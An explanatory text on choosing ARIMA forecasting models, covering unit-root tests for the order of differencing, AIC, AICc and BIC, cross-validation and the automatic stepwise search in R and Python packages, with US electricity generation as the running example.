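The default test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, treats the series as the sum of a stationary part and a random walk. Its null hypothesis is that the random walk's steps have zero variance, which would make the walk constant and the series stationary around a fixed level.

To calculate the statistic, subtract the mean from every value and let S_t be the sum of the first t deviations. Then

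KPSS = (S_1² + … + S_T²) / (T²V)

In a stationary series the positive and negative deviations soon offset each other and the sums stay small. In a wandering series, long runs of deviations with the same sign make them large. V is an estimate of the long-run variance, which allows for correlation between neighbouring deviations:

V = γ_0 + 2[w_1γ_1 + … + w_Lγ_L], with w_k = 1 − k/(L + 1)

Here γ_0 is the variance of the deviations, γ_k is their covariance k periods apart, and L is the number of lags the analyst includes. At the 5% level, the test rejects stationarity around a level if the statistic exceeds 0.463. Kagalwala (2022) obtained almost the same critical value, 0.461, by simulation for very long series. *kpsstest*, the paper that reports this value, adds the test to the statistics program Stata with critical values for short series.

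Electricity generation was below its mean in every year up to 1975 and above it in every year afterwards, so the running sum of its deviations, S_t, reaches about −26,700. With one lag the statistic is 2.81, far above the critical value, so the series needs differencing. For the yearly changes, S_t is the gap between generation and a straight line from the first observation to the last. This gap never exceeds 297, and the statistic is 0.17. The test no longer rejects stationarity, so d = 1.

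The forecast package does the same. Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild document a function that repeats the test at the 5% level and returns the smallest number of differences, up to two, at which the test does not reject its null hypothesis. The p-values that R prints can mislead here because they are limited to the range 0.01 to 0.1, so a printed 0.1 means "at least 0.1".

### Trend line or random walk?

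A series can fail a test for a fixed level without being a random walk. A straight trend line with white noise around it would also fail, because its level changes over time. The distinction matters because the trend line's prediction intervals are much narrower than a random walk's at long horizons.

A second version of the KPSS test uses deviations from a fitted line instead of the mean, and its 5% critical value is about 0.15. For electricity, the statistic is 0.23 with one lag, which rejects stationarity around the line, and 0.135 with three lags, which does not. Either number of lags is defensible with 55 observations, so the test is inconclusive.

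Dickey–Fuller tests start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the series has a unit root. This means that the autoregressive polynomial contains a factor (1 − B), as it does for a random walk. The version with a trend estimates the regression

y_t − y_{t−1} = a + bt + γy_{t−1} + e_t

If γ is zero, the level has no effect on the next change and shocks are permanent. If γ is negative, the series is pulled back towards a trend line. For electricity the estimate is −0.17, which would mean that 17% of any gap between the series and its trend closes each year. The test does not reject a unit root, even though the estimate is 2.6 standard errors below zero and would be significant in an ordinary regression. Under a unit root, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error doesn't follow the usual t distribution, and the 5% critical value for a series of this length is about −3.5. The augmented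 Dickey–Fuller (ADF) test adds lagged changes to the regression to allow for more autocorrelation.

With three lags in the KPSS test, neither test rejects its null hypothesis for electricity. *Stationarity and detrending (ADF/KPSS)*, a guide for the Python library statsmodels, classifies a series with these results as trend stationary and recommends removing the trend. That treats two failures to reject as evidence for one of the hypotheses. Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt (1990), in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*, more convincingly interpret such results to mean that most economic series contain little information about whether they have a unit root. The best evidence against the trend line for electricity is still the long runs of residuals on one side of it, but a stationary series that returns to its trend slowly could also produce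 those runs.

The choice of null hypothesis also affects the automatic choice of d. The KPSS procedure stops differencing at the first failure to reject, and the ADF procedure stops at the first rejection, so KPSS chooses fewer differences when the data provide little evidence either way. For electricity, both stop at one difference, because a Dickey–Fuller test on the changes gives a ratio of about −6. Their choices can differ widely for other series. *Unit root tests and ARIMA models* (Hyndsight, 2014) includes a reader's question about a series for which the KPSS test chose no differences and the ADF test chose two. The resulting models were an ARIMA(1,0,0), whose forecasts settle at a fixed level, and an ARIMA(1,2,1), whose forecasts follow a straight line with rapidly widening intervals.

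### What the wrong d costs

Hyndman and Khandakar argue for using as few differences as possible because over-differencing harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals. They therefore prefer the KPSS test to tests whose null hypothesis is a unit root, which bias the choice towards more differences.

If yearly changes are a constant plus white noise, differencing them again gives e_t − e_{t−1}, a moving-average model with θ = −1. This model is on the boundary of invertibility, and its neighbouring values have a correlation of −0.5, whereas the original changes were uncorrelated. The second differences of the electricity series have a correlation of −0.44, which is a clear sign that the series has been differenced once too often.

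An estimate of exactly −1 for θ would cancel the extra difference, but the estimate is rarely exactly −1, and Hyndman and Khandakar's algorithm rejects models this close to the boundary. If the estimate is −0.9, a one-unit shock raises the forecast level by 1 in the first year, 1.1 in the second and 1.9 in the tenth. With the same one-step variance, the ten-year interval is 48% wider than the random walk's. With no moving-average term, d = 2 gives a 95% interval of 1,189 to 6,297 for electricity in 2013.

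The choice between d = 0 and d = 1 is more evenly balanced. The table shows the forecast errors when a random walk is modelled as a process that returns to a known mean with φ = 0.9, and when that process is modelled as a random walk. Both processes have shocks of standard deviation 1. The actual error is the root mean square error, assuming no estimation error in the parameters.

| True process | Model used | Horizon | Stated standard error | Actual error |
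|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.9 | Random walk | 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| φ = 0.9 | Random walk | 10 | 3.24 | 2.62 |
| φ = 0.9 | Random walk | 25 | 5.13 | 3.13 |
| Random walk | φ = 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | at least 1.00 |
| Random walk | φ = 0.9 | 10 | 2.15 | at least 3.16 |
| Random walk | φ = 0.9 | 25 | 2.29 | at least 5.00 |

One period ahead, the mistake hardly matters. At 25 periods, unnecessary differencing makes the interval 64% too wide and the forecast error 37% larger than the minimum of 2.29. Failing to difference when it is needed is worse, because the stated 95% interval would contain the outcome at most 63% of the time. It would do so less often if the latest value is far from the assumed mean, because the model wrongly forecasts a return to that mean. Someone who mainly wants to avoid understating risk therefore has good reason to difference when in doubt between zero and one, but this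 reasoning does not extend to a second difference.

Hyndman and Khandakar cite Hendry (1997) for a contrary view. The main argument for it is that differencing can improve forecasts after a sudden shift, even when the series has no unit root. Suppose a series with a mean of 100 and φ = 0.5 moves permanently to a mean of 120. A model that still uses the old mean will then forecast about 110, and its forecasts will stay about 10 too low on average until someone re-estimates it. A random walk misses by about 20 when the shift happens and is then right on average.

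But a model that adapts quickly also responds to noise. From 2003, the simplest d = 2 model forecasts electricity generation of 3,617 for 2025, about 812 below the actual figure, while the random walk with drift misses by 866. From 2002, the same d = 2 model forecasts 6,662 and misses by more than 2,200. The 2003 forecast was closer because it happened to follow a year in which generation fell, not because the model had captured the end of growth.

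*Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, by Diebold and Kilian, compares always differencing, never differencing and letting a unit-root test decide. They studied a process with one autoregressive term and a trend, varying its persistence, the sample size and the forecast horizon. Testing first routinely gave more accurate forecasts than always differencing, but it beat never differencing only under certain conditions. This supports using a test, although their process has no sudden shifts of the kind that make differencing attractive.

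Taking an extra difference sometimes has almost no effect on forecast accuracy. OTexts forecasts two years of monthly corticosteroid drug sales in Australia, a series for which the need for a first difference was unclear after seasonal differencing. The best model without the first difference had a root mean squared error of 0.0619 over those two years, and the best model with it had 0.0622.

### Weak tests on short series

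Dickey–Fuller tests have little power to distinguish a unit root from a φ just below 1. *Size Distortions of Tests of the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity* (Caner and Kilian, 2000) shows that the KPSS test, with the usual critical values, can reject stationarity far too often when a series is stationary but very persistent. This weakens Hyndman and Khandakar's argument for the KPSS test, because it can also lead to unnecessary differencing of such series.

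The KPSS test is less reliable on short series. In Kagalwala's simulations, a version that assumes a mean of zero detected non-stationarity in 55% of series with 50 observations and 87% of series with 200. A generalised version that allows for a level or a trend detected it every time, but with 50 observations it also wrongly rejected stationarity for 8.8% of stationary series, instead of the intended 5%. These rates are all multiples of 1/125, which suggests that each comes from only 125 simulated series, so they are rough.

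The result of the KPSS test can depend heavily on the number of lags, as in the last ten years of the electricity data. Generation rose by 600 between 1994 and 2003, and the series looks clearly nonstationary in a plot. The KPSS statistic for level stationarity is 0.97 with no lags and 0.58 with one, and both values indicate differencing. With two lags it is 0.44, just below the critical value, so an automatic procedure using that setting would choose d = 0 and forecast a return to the ten-year average of 3,610. With so few observations, it is safer to plot the series, fit the model with and without the extra difference, and compare the forecasts at the horizon that matters.

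## Scoring candidate models with the corrected AIC

One round of differencing leaves 54 yearly changes in US electricity generation to model. The forecaster must still choose how many lagged values and lagged errors to include. Fit to past data isn't enough to make this choice, because a larger model can always reproduce a smaller one by setting the extra coefficients to zero, so its best fit is at least as good. With drift alone, the root mean square residual is 50.4. One autoregressive term lowers it to 50.0, and the ARIMA(2,1,2) that the software selects lowers it to about 45. Further terms would keep lowering it whether or not they improved the forecasts.

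### Where the penalty comes from

AIC estimates how well a fitted model would do on new data from the same process. In *The AIC Criterion*, Pollock derives it by taking the estimates from one sample and scoring them on a hypothetical second, independent sample.

Suppose the yearly changes are independent and normal, with an unknown mean and a known variance σ². The estimated mean is the average of the n changes, which minimizes the sum of their squared deviations. The expected value of that sum is (n − 1)σ², compared with nσ² around the true mean. In a second sample of n changes, the expected sum of squares around the first sample's average is (n + 1)σ². The noise in the new changes contributes nσ², and the error in the average contributes n × σ²/n = σ².

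If L is the likelihood, −2 log L equals the sum of squares divided by σ², plus a constant. Its expected value is therefore 2 higher on the new data than on the old. Half of this gap comes from fitting noise in the first sample and half from using a slightly wrong mean in the second. Each further parameter adds about the same amount, so with k parameters the maximised log-likelihood overstates the expected fit to new data by about k. Correcting for this gives

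AIC = −2 log L + 2k

and the model with the lowest value is the best candidate.

### The correction for short series

In practice σ² is unknown too, and estimating it makes the gap larger. A linear regression with normal errors and r coefficients has k = r + 1 parameters, counting σ². The expected sum of squares on new data is (n + r)σ², which the likelihood divides by the estimate σ̂². That estimate comes from residuals that are too small, so the ratio is too large on average. The exact expected value of the ratio is n(n + r)/(n − r − 2), compared with n on the original data. Subtracting n and substituting k for r + 1 gives a gap of

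2kn/(n − k − 1) = 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The first term on the right is AIC's penalty, and the second is the small-sample correction:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

The correction grows quickly when the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations:

| Parameters (k) | n = 20 | n = 54 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 6.46 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
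| 10 | 24.4 | 5.1 | 1.2 |

With 200 observations it rarely changes the choice. With 20, a model with six parameters has a total penalty of 18.5 instead of 12.

Sugiura proposed the correction for linear regression in 1978. According to *A corrected AIC for the selection of seemingly unrelated regressions models* (2009), Hurvich and Tsai extended it to nonlinear regressions and autoregressions in 1989, and later work extended it to ARMA models, which combine lagged values and lagged errors. The calculation above is exact only for regression. It is approximate for autoregressions because their explanatory variables are earlier values of the same series. *Finite sample improvement of Akaike's Information Criterion* (2018) notes that mathematical analysis has justified AICc only for linear regressions and autoregressions. For models with lagged errors, the formula is a reasonable approximation.

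Hurvich and Tsai also showed that AICc chooses models better than AIC in small samples. Matsuda (2022) proves in *Inadmissibility of the corrected Akaike information criterion* that AICc can be improved on for linear regression. AICc is the best unbiased estimate of a model's average performance over all possible data sets, but other estimates come closer to the performance of the model fitted to the data at hand. In simulations, these alternatives often chose variables better than AICc.

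### Counting k and n

An ARIMA model's k includes every autoregressive and moving-average coefficient, the constant if there is one, and σ². Hyndman and Khandakar leave σ² out of their formula for AIC, which lowers every model's AIC by 2 and does not change the ranking. Leaving it out of AICc can change the ranking, because the correction is not proportional to k. The textbook section *Estimation and order selection* counts σ² and recommends AICc over the alternatives.

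The n in the correction is the number of differenced observations, which is 54 for the electricity series.

Programs also differ in which constants they keep in the AIC. In *AIC calculations* (2023), Hyndman explains why two R functions report different AICs for the same regression. For the electricity series, the constant n(ln 2π + 1) is 153.2, so a program that omits it would report an AIC of 427.3 for the drift model instead of 580.5. Differences between models are unaffected as long as all the scores come from the same function.

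### Three models of the electricity series

For a model with normal errors, the maximised likelihood depends only on n and the estimated variance:

−2 log L = n[ln(2πσ̂²) + 1]

Here σ̂² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n. Without drift it is 6,862, the average squared yearly change. Subtracting the mean change of 65.8 before squaring reduces it to 2,536. Adding one autoregressive term multiplies this by about 1 − r², where r = 0.122 is the correlation between successive changes, giving 2,498. This last step uses the Yule–Walker approximation, which sets the autoregressive coefficient equal to r.

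The fourth row of the table shows the automatically selected model and its scores from Hyndman's course slides, *Transformations for variance stabilization*. The BIC column shows a related criterion with a heavier penalty.

| Model of the yearly changes | k | −2 log L | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 1 | 630.3 | 632.3 | 632.3 | 634.3 |
| Drift | 2 | 576.5 | 580.5 | 580.7 | 584.5 |
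| Drift and one autoregressive term | 3 | 575.7 | 581.7 | 582.2 | 587.7 |
| ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift | 6 | 566.7 | 578.7 | 580.5 | 590.6 |

Hyndsight's *Facts and fallacies of the AIC* points out that AIC requires the likelihood to be maximised, which Yule–Walker estimates don't quite do. Using them is harmless here, because maximising the likelihood instead changes the third model's AICc by less than 0.1.

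Only the differences between scores are meaningful. *AIC model selection and multimodel inference in behavioral ecology* (Burnham, Anderson and Huyvaert, 2010) treats these differences as measures of the strength of evidence, not as significance tests. A common conversion turns a difference of Δ into odds of e^(Δ/2) to 1 in favour of the lower-scoring model. The difference of 51.6 between the models with and without drift gives odds of more than 100 billion to 1, so the drift belongs in the model. This agrees with the earlier finding that the drift is 9.5 standard errors from zero.

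The drift model's corrected AIC is 1.4 lower than that of the model with an autoregressive term, which gives odds of only about 2 to 1 in favor of the drift model. The extra term lowers −2 log L by 0.8 but raises the penalty by 2.2. It would have lowered the corrected AIC if the correlation between successive changes had been above 0.20 or below −0.20.

The choice between the drift model and the ARIMA(2,1,2) is closer still. The ARIMA(2,1,2)'s four extra coefficients lower −2 log L by 9.8, which gives it an advantage of 1.8 in AIC but only 0.3 in AICc. (Leaving σ² out of k would make the AICc advantage 0.6.) The software selects the ARIMA(2,1,2), but 0.3 is practically a tie, and the forecaster could reasonably use the simpler model.

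A few new observations can also reverse a small gap in AICc. In 2000 the correlation between successive changes was 0.30, and AICc would have favoured the autoregressive term over drift alone by 2.6 points. Generation then fell by 65.5, rose by 121.9 and fell by 10.5. Those three changes cut the correlation to 0.12 and gave the drift model the lower AICc.

### BIC and the choice between efficiency and consistency

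The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with ln n:

BIC = −2 log L + k ln n

BIC's penalty of ln n per parameter is heavier than AIC's for any series of eight or more observations. For the electricity series it is 3.99, and the drift model's BIC is 6.1 points lower than that of the ARIMA(2,1,2). The Hannan–Quinn criterion, whose penalty is 2 ln ln n per parameter, or 2.77 for this series, is also lower for the drift model.

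In a teaching exercise, Davison and Forster (2011) simulated series of 20 and 100 observations from a model with two lagged values and found that AICc was stricter than AIC but less strict than BIC. With very short series, AICc is less strict than BIC only for small models. At n = 20, going from three parameters to four adds 3.2 to AICc's penalty and 3.0 to BIC's, and AICc's increase grows with each further parameter.

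The heavier penalty makes BIC consistent, meaning that if the true model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches 1 as the series gets longer. AIC is not consistent, because an unnecessary parameter lowers −2 log L by a random amount that exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 about 16% of the time, however long the series. The chance of exceeding BIC's penalty of ln n is 4.6% at 54 observations and 0.9% at 1,000, and it keeps falling as n grows.

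*Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* (Hellstern and Shojaie, 2025) shows the effect in simulations. For a single series with two lags, AIC found the correct number of lags about 60% of the time with 2,000 observations and did little better with 5,000. For ten series modelled jointly with three lags, AIC was almost always right from 2,000 observations onwards. An unnecessary lag in the ten-series model adds 100 coefficients instead of one, and these are very unlikely to improve the fit enough to offset their penalty.

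The argument for AIC is that the true model may not be among the candidates. For example, a moving-average model with θ = 0.5 is equivalent to an infinite autoregression with coefficients 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on. Any finite autoregression only approximates it, and a longer series justifies estimating more coefficients. When Davison and Forster fitted autoregressions to data from a moving-average model, AIC chose higher orders as the series got longer. This is appropriate here, though it would be overfitting if the true order were small.

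In this setting, AIC is efficient, meaning that the forecast error of the model it selects approaches that of the best candidate as the series grows. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) credits Ing and Wei with proving this in 2005 for infinite-order autoregressions when the analyst forecasts the same series used for fitting, as is usual in practice. *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes* reports that a stronger form of efficiency holds when forecasting an independent copy of the series, but that simulations suggest it is very hard to achieve when forecasting the original.

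The choice depends partly on the purpose. BIC is better for finding how many lags a process really has, if that number is finite and small. Forecasters of economic or business data seldom have reason to believe that any candidate is exactly true, which favours AIC or AICc. The statistician David Findley gives examples in which BIC selects the smaller of two models although the larger one predicts better. Both properties concern very long series, though, so they give limited guidance with 54 observations. The survey *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) describes an intermediate case in which the best order depends on the sample size as long as the data set is small. Even if the true order is finite, a model with fewer terms can forecast better until there are enough data to estimate them all.

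### Time-series cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates performance on new data directly. For a time series, the analyst refits the model at each successive origin and forecasts the next value, as in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasting. The average squared error needs no penalty because each forecast is compared with a value that was not used to fit the model.

For the electricity series, 20 one-year forecasts for 1984 to 2003, with the parameters re-estimated each year, give these root mean squared errors:

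| Model | 1984–2003 | 1984–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 100.7 | 103.9 |
| Drift | 67.5 | 61.3 |
| Drift and one autoregressive term | 69.9 | 60.3 |

Over the full period, the test ranks the models in the same order as AICc. If the test stops in 2000, the model with the autoregressive term comes out slightly ahead, as it would have with AICc that year. Agreement between the two methods is weak evidence because both respond to the same few observations. The 1989 jump alone accounts for 43% of the drift model's total squared error.

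Hyndman and Khandakar prefer penalised fit, arguing that withheld data often provide too few errors for reliable conclusions. Snyder and Ord (2009), in *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, report that AIC worked slightly better on average than validation on withheld data, but they were choosing among exponential smoothing methods rather than ARIMA models. Cross-validation is more flexible because it can compare models with different amounts of differencing, or methods that have no likelihood. With several hundred observations, its main drawback is computing time.

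### A one-step criterion

The likelihood of a time series is the product of the density of the first value, the density of the second given the first, the density of the third given the first two, and so on. Each factor depends on the error in forecasting one period ahead. AICc therefore estimates how well a model would forecast the next value. Köstenberger (2025) poses the problem the same way in *Sharp oracle inequalities and universality of the AIC and FPE* when explaining why AIC works.

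If a model were exactly right and its parameters were known, it would also give the best forecasts at longer horizons. An approximate model may not, and two models with nearly equal AICc values can have noticeably different long-range intervals. The ARIMA(2,1,2) for electricity has a one-step standard error of 47.6, compared with 50.8 for the drift model, so its interval for next year is 6% narrower. But a one-unit shock eventually raises its forecast level by (1 + 1.528 + 0.834)/(1 + 1.303 + 0.433) = 1.23, compared with 1 in the drift model. At long horizons its intervals are therefore about 15% wider, ignoring uncertainty in the parameters. The AICc gap of 0.3 is almost no help in choosing between these intervals for a power station that will run for decades.

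A forecaster interested in one horizon can run the cross-validation at that horizon, though this leaves fewer forecasts and makes their errors overlap. Another option is to change the penalty. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting Models*, a Monash University thesis, used simulated series to estimate the penalties that minimise forecast error, and its method beat the existing criteria at every horizon. This suggests that a penalty of 2 per parameter is not best for every forecasting task, but penalties tuned on simulated series may not suit real data.

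### What the score leaves out

Like AIC, AICc cannot compare models with different d, or models fitted to data on different transformed scales. For example, a random walk with drift has an AICc of 581 when fitted to electricity generation in the original units and −203 when fitted to its logarithm. The 784-point gap comes almost entirely from the change of units, because yearly changes in the logarithm are tiny, which makes their probability densities high.

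Converting the logarithmic model's densities back to kilowatt-hours makes its AICc comparable with that of the drift model in the original units. The conversion adds 798.6, which is twice the sum of the logarithms of the 54 values from 1950 to 2003, and raises the AICc to 595. This is 14 points worse than the drift model, which supports the earlier choice not to take logarithms. Software usually prints the score without this adjustment, so the analyst has to make it by hand.

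AICc also ranks the candidates without showing whether any of them is adequate. All four electricity models, including the best-scoring one, assume normal errors with constant variance. But the 1989 rise is 3.8 standard deviations above the mean change, a deviation that large would occur in less than 1% of normal samples of this size, and the yearly changes vary more in later decades. *Modeling and Forecasting with ARMA Processes*, a chapter of Brockwell and Davis's textbook, says that minimising AICc can systematise much of the choice, but it bases the final selection on a variety of goodness-of-fit tests. The simplest checks are to plot the residuals and calculate their correlations at several lags.

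Finally, the penalty accounts for the number of parameters in each model but not for the number of models tried. Suppose the yearly changes were white noise around a constant, and an analyst tried adding each of the first ten lags on its own. With 54 observations, each useless lag would have about a 13% chance of lowering AICc, and the chance that at least one did so would be about 76%. The selected model's AICc and estimated one-step variance would then both be too low. Analysts usually calculate prediction intervals as though they had chosen the model before seeing the data, so the intervals tend to be too narrow.

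## The automatic search for p and q

If p and q each range from 0 to 5, there are 36 combinations of orders for the yearly changes in US electricity generation, or 72 models counting versions with and without drift. A computer can fit all of them quickly. A retailer with thousands of monthly sales series has a harder problem, because seasonal terms raise the number of candidates to 648 for each series. Hyndman and Khandakar therefore designed a search that fits only a small fraction of the candidates.

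### The algorithm

The search starts once the KPSS tests have fixed d. For non-seasonal data it has three steps:

1. Fit ARIMA(2,d,2), ARIMA(0,d,0), ARIMA(1,d,0) and ARIMA(0,d,1), with a constant unless d is 2. The one with the lowest AIC becomes the current model.
2. Fit the current model's neighbours, which differ from it by one in p, by one in q, by one in both, or by having or lacking the constant. As soon as a neighbour has a lower AIC, it becomes the current model and this step begins again.
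3. Stop when no neighbour has a lower AIC.

A non-seasonal model has at most nine neighbours and a seasonal model at most 17. The starting list contains one fairly large model and three small ones, so the search can begin from either a large or a small model.

By default, p and q cannot exceed 5. The algorithm also rejects any model that causes errors during estimation, on the reasoning that a model that is hard to fit is probably a bad one for the data. It rejects models that are almost non-stationary or almost non-invertible, meaning those with a root close to 1 in absolute value. The original threshold was 1.001, which rules out an MA(1) model whose coefficient θ is beyond about ±0.999. The roots of the ARIMA(2,1,2) model for electricity are well above this threshold, with absolute values of 1.52 for the autoregressive roots and 1.10 for the moving-average roots.

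Hyndman and Khandakar point out that the algorithm is guaranteed to return a model. The list of candidates is finite, and ARIMA(0,d,0) has no roots that could disqualify it. If every other candidate is rejected, the result is a random walk or white noise, possibly with a constant.

The software has changed since the 2008 paper. According to the forecast package's change log, version 3.17 replaced AIC with AICc as the default criterion and limited p and q to a third of the series length. The current code, in Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R* (2026), adds a fifth starting model, ARIMA(0,d,0) without a constant. It raises the root threshold to 1.01 and stops with a warning after 94 models. It also contains an error message for when no model fits, so the guarantee depends on being able to estimate the simplest model, which is nearly always possible.

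### Two searches

For the electricity series, the five starting models have these scores:

| Starting model | AICc |
|---|---|
| ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift | 580.5 |
| ARIMA(0,1,0) with drift | 580.7 |
| ARIMA(1,1,0) with drift | 582.2 |
| ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift | 582.3 |
| ARIMA(0,1,0) without drift | 632.3 |

ARIMA(2,1,2) has the best score by 0.3 and becomes the current model. None of its nine neighbours improves on it, so the search selects this starting model after at most 14 fits.

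This result depended on the choice of starting models. Without ARIMA(2,1,2) on the list, the search would have started from the random walk with drift, whose only untested neighbour is ARIMA(1,1,1). It would then have stopped there unless ARIMA(1,1,1) scored in the 0.3 gap between the top two models.

The criterion matters just as much. The random walk with drift has a lower BIC than ARIMA(2,1,2), and none of the random walk's neighbours improves on it. With `ic = "bic"`, the same software would therefore return the random walk with drift for the same data.

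The example below shows a longer search, for a series of about 100 observations with d = 1. The AICc values are invented, but the models are fitted in the same order as in the current code.

| Stage | Models fitted | AICc | Current model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2,1,2), (0,1,0), (1,1,0), (0,1,1), all with drift | 412.6, 418.9, 411.8, 410.3 | |
| | (0,1,0) without drift | 420.1 | (0,1,1) with drift |
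| First round | (1,1,1) with drift | 408.9 | (1,1,1) with drift |
| Second round | (2,1,1), (1,1,2), (0,1,2), (2,1,0), all with drift | 410.7, 411.0, 409.8, 410.9 | (1,1,1) with drift |
| | (1,1,1) without drift | 407.6 | (1,1,1) without drift |
| Third round | The seven untested neighbours, all without drift | 408.9 to 411.6 | (1,1,1) without drift |

The search stops after 18 of the 72 possible fits. In the first round it moves to ARIMA(1,1,1) without checking whether another neighbour is better. The order in which the code fits the neighbours can therefore affect where the search ends.

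### How a search can miss the lowest AICc

Suppose that in the invented example ARIMA(0,1,4) without drift had an AICc of 405.9. The search would miss it, because it was not a neighbour of any current model. A stepwise search stops at a model with a lower AICc than all its neighbours, but a model further away may have a lower AICc still.

Setting `stepwise = FALSE` in the forecast package replaces this search with a full one. The documentation in *R/newarima2.R* recommends this setting, together with `approximation = FALSE`, for analysing a single series when time allows. By default, however, the full search considers only models whose orders add up to 5 or less, a limit that does not apply to the stepwise search. For non-seasonal data, this leaves 21 of the 36 combinations of p and q and excludes ARIMA(3,1,3), which the stepwise search can reach. Searching all 36 also requires raising `max.order`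 to 10.

The second risk comes from approximating the likelihood. The exact likelihood accounts for the unknown errors before the first observation. Conditional sum of squares (CSS) is a faster approximation that treats the first few observations as given, sets the earlier errors to zero and minimises the sum of squared residuals. The forecast package uses CSS during the search when a series has more than 150 observations or a seasonal period above 12. It then re-estimates the best-scoring model with the exact likelihood and tries the second-best only if that fit fails, so it can miss a runner-up with a lower exact AICc.

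R Project's *test-arima.R* (2024), a file of automated tests for the fable package, includes an example that uses the monthly number of accidental deaths in the US and limits every order to 0 or 1. With the exact likelihood, the software selects ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1)₁₂. With the approximation, it selects ARIMA(0,1,1)(1,1,0)₁₂, which has a lagged seasonal value in place of a lagged seasonal error. The developers wrote both results into the tests, so they evidently regard the difference as normal.

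Even the "exact" fit can miss the highest likelihood, because the software maximises the likelihood numerically and can stop at a local peak. *arima2*, an R package by Jesse Wheeler and Edward Ionides, repeats the fit from random starting values. According to its R-universe description, this frequently gives a likelihood at least as high as R's standard function does. If the standard fit of a candidate model stops at a lower peak, the model's AICc is too high and the search may pass over it.

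*8.7 ARIMA modelling in R*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, says that either the approximations or the stepwise search can miss the model with the lowest AICc. This matters more when the chosen model's AICc is further above the minimum. A difference of half a point is harmless, because AICc can't reliably separate models that close.

### Defaults in four packages

The fable package succeeds forecast, and Hyndman co-wrote both. The *fable* documentation (O'Hara-Wild, Hyndman and Wang, 2026) gives the same criterion and the same thresholds for the approximation, but a different limit on the orders, with p + q + P + Q at most 6 in both stepwise and full searches. Setting `greedy = FALSE` stops the search from moving to the first improvement it finds.

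StatsForecast, a Python library from Nixtla, includes a translation of the forecast package's search. By default, it uses the exact likelihood for series of any length. It also treats the data as non-seasonal unless the user sets `season_length`, a setting that is easy to overlook with monthly data.

ARIMA_PLUS, a forecasting function in Google's cloud database BigQuery, differs much more from the others. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *ARIMA_PLUS*. It first removes holiday effects, outliers, seasonal patterns and sudden shifts in level, then fits a non-seasonal ARIMA model to what is left. It selects that model by AIC, not AICc.

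| Software | Criterion | Default limit on the orders | Likelihood during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| forecast | AICc | p and q up to 5; total up to 5 in a full search | CSS above 150 observations or period 12 |
| fable | AICc | p and q up to 5; total up to 6 | CSS above 150 observations or period 12 |
| StatsForecast | AICc | Same as forecast | Exact |
| ARIMA_PLUS | AIC | p + q up to 2 | Exact |

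The limit in ARIMA_PLUS leaves only six combinations of p and q, and the ARIMA(2,1,2) for electricity is not among them. Cheng and colleagues chose this limit after an experiment on the 42 public data sets of the Monash forecasting repository. As they raised the limit step by step, fitting took much longer in total and the forecasts became slightly worse, as measured by average MASE. They explain that the search improves the fit of only one component of the forecast and that AIC does not directly measure forecast accuracy.

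The result applies most directly to ARIMA_PLUS, where earlier steps have already removed much of the pattern that extra lags might have captured. But Hyndman speculated in 2001, as cited by Hyndman and Khandakar, that having so many candidates also harms forecasts from ordinary ARIMA models by adding uncertainty about which model to use. If so, a more thorough search doesn't guarantee better forecasts, and restricting a benchmark to small models is reasonable as long as the report states the restriction.

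By default, ARIMA_PLUS also uses only the latest 1,024 values for the trend model. In the same experiments, raising this limit from 128 values to 2,048 lowered the average MASE by 1.86% and increased training time by about 58%.

### When two packages disagree

R Works' *Down a Rabbit Hole with ARIMA Models*, a 2025 blog post, describes a case in which the forecast and fable packages chose different models for the same data. The data were about 1,650 hourly values of an electricity series labelled BE, with the last 24 hours held back for testing. The forecast package chose ARIMA(2,1,1)(1,0,1)₂₄ and fable chose ARIMA(0,1,4)(0,0,2)₂₄. The blogger then tried three more fits in fable. The table gives the AICc printed with each fit, because the post's closing table attaches several of the values to the wrong models. RMSE is the root mean squared error over the 24 test hours.

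| Model | Where it came from | AICc | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,1)(1,0,1) | forecast, default search | 15,581.1 | 4.97 |
| (2,1,1)(1,0,1) | fable, orders set by hand | 15,582.2 | 4.95 |
| (2,1,1)(0,0,2) | fable, full search | 15,588.6 | 5.19 |
| (0,1,4)(0,0,2) | fable, default search | 15,598.6 | 5.04 |
| (0,1,3)(0,0,2) | fable, orders set by hand | 15,606.0 | 4.95 |

R Works explains the disagreement by noting that ARIMA models with different orders can behave almost identically. This explains why the forecasts are similar, but not why fable chose the model it did. When fable fitted the forecast package's model, the AICc was 16.4 points lower than for the model fable had selected. A search that ranked models by their exact AICc should have ranked the forecast package's model higher.

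The stepwise search doesn't fully explain this either, because the full search also missed the better model, by 6.4 points, even though that model's orders add up to 5, within the limit of 6. The most likely cause is the approximation, which the series is long enough to trigger in both packages and which the blogger never turned off. The approximate score contains n times the logarithm of the estimated variance, so with n around 1,650, a 1% error in that variance moves the score by about 16 points, as much as the whole gap.

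Both packages used the approximation, so something else must have made their searches diverge. The cause may be a difference in the data. For fable, the blogger converted the hours to clock times and filled any gaps with missing values. The same model has slightly different coefficients in the two packages, which suggests that the two series were not quite identical. An inserted missing hour would barely affect the exact likelihood but could distort the approximate one, because CSS does not handle missing values properly. Running both packages on identical data with `approximation = FALSE` would settle the question, but the post does not include that run.

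The disagreement made little difference to the forecasts. All five models had RMSEs between 4.95 and 5.19, and one day of test data isn't enough to rank them. The model with the worst AICc had the lowest RMSE by a small margin.

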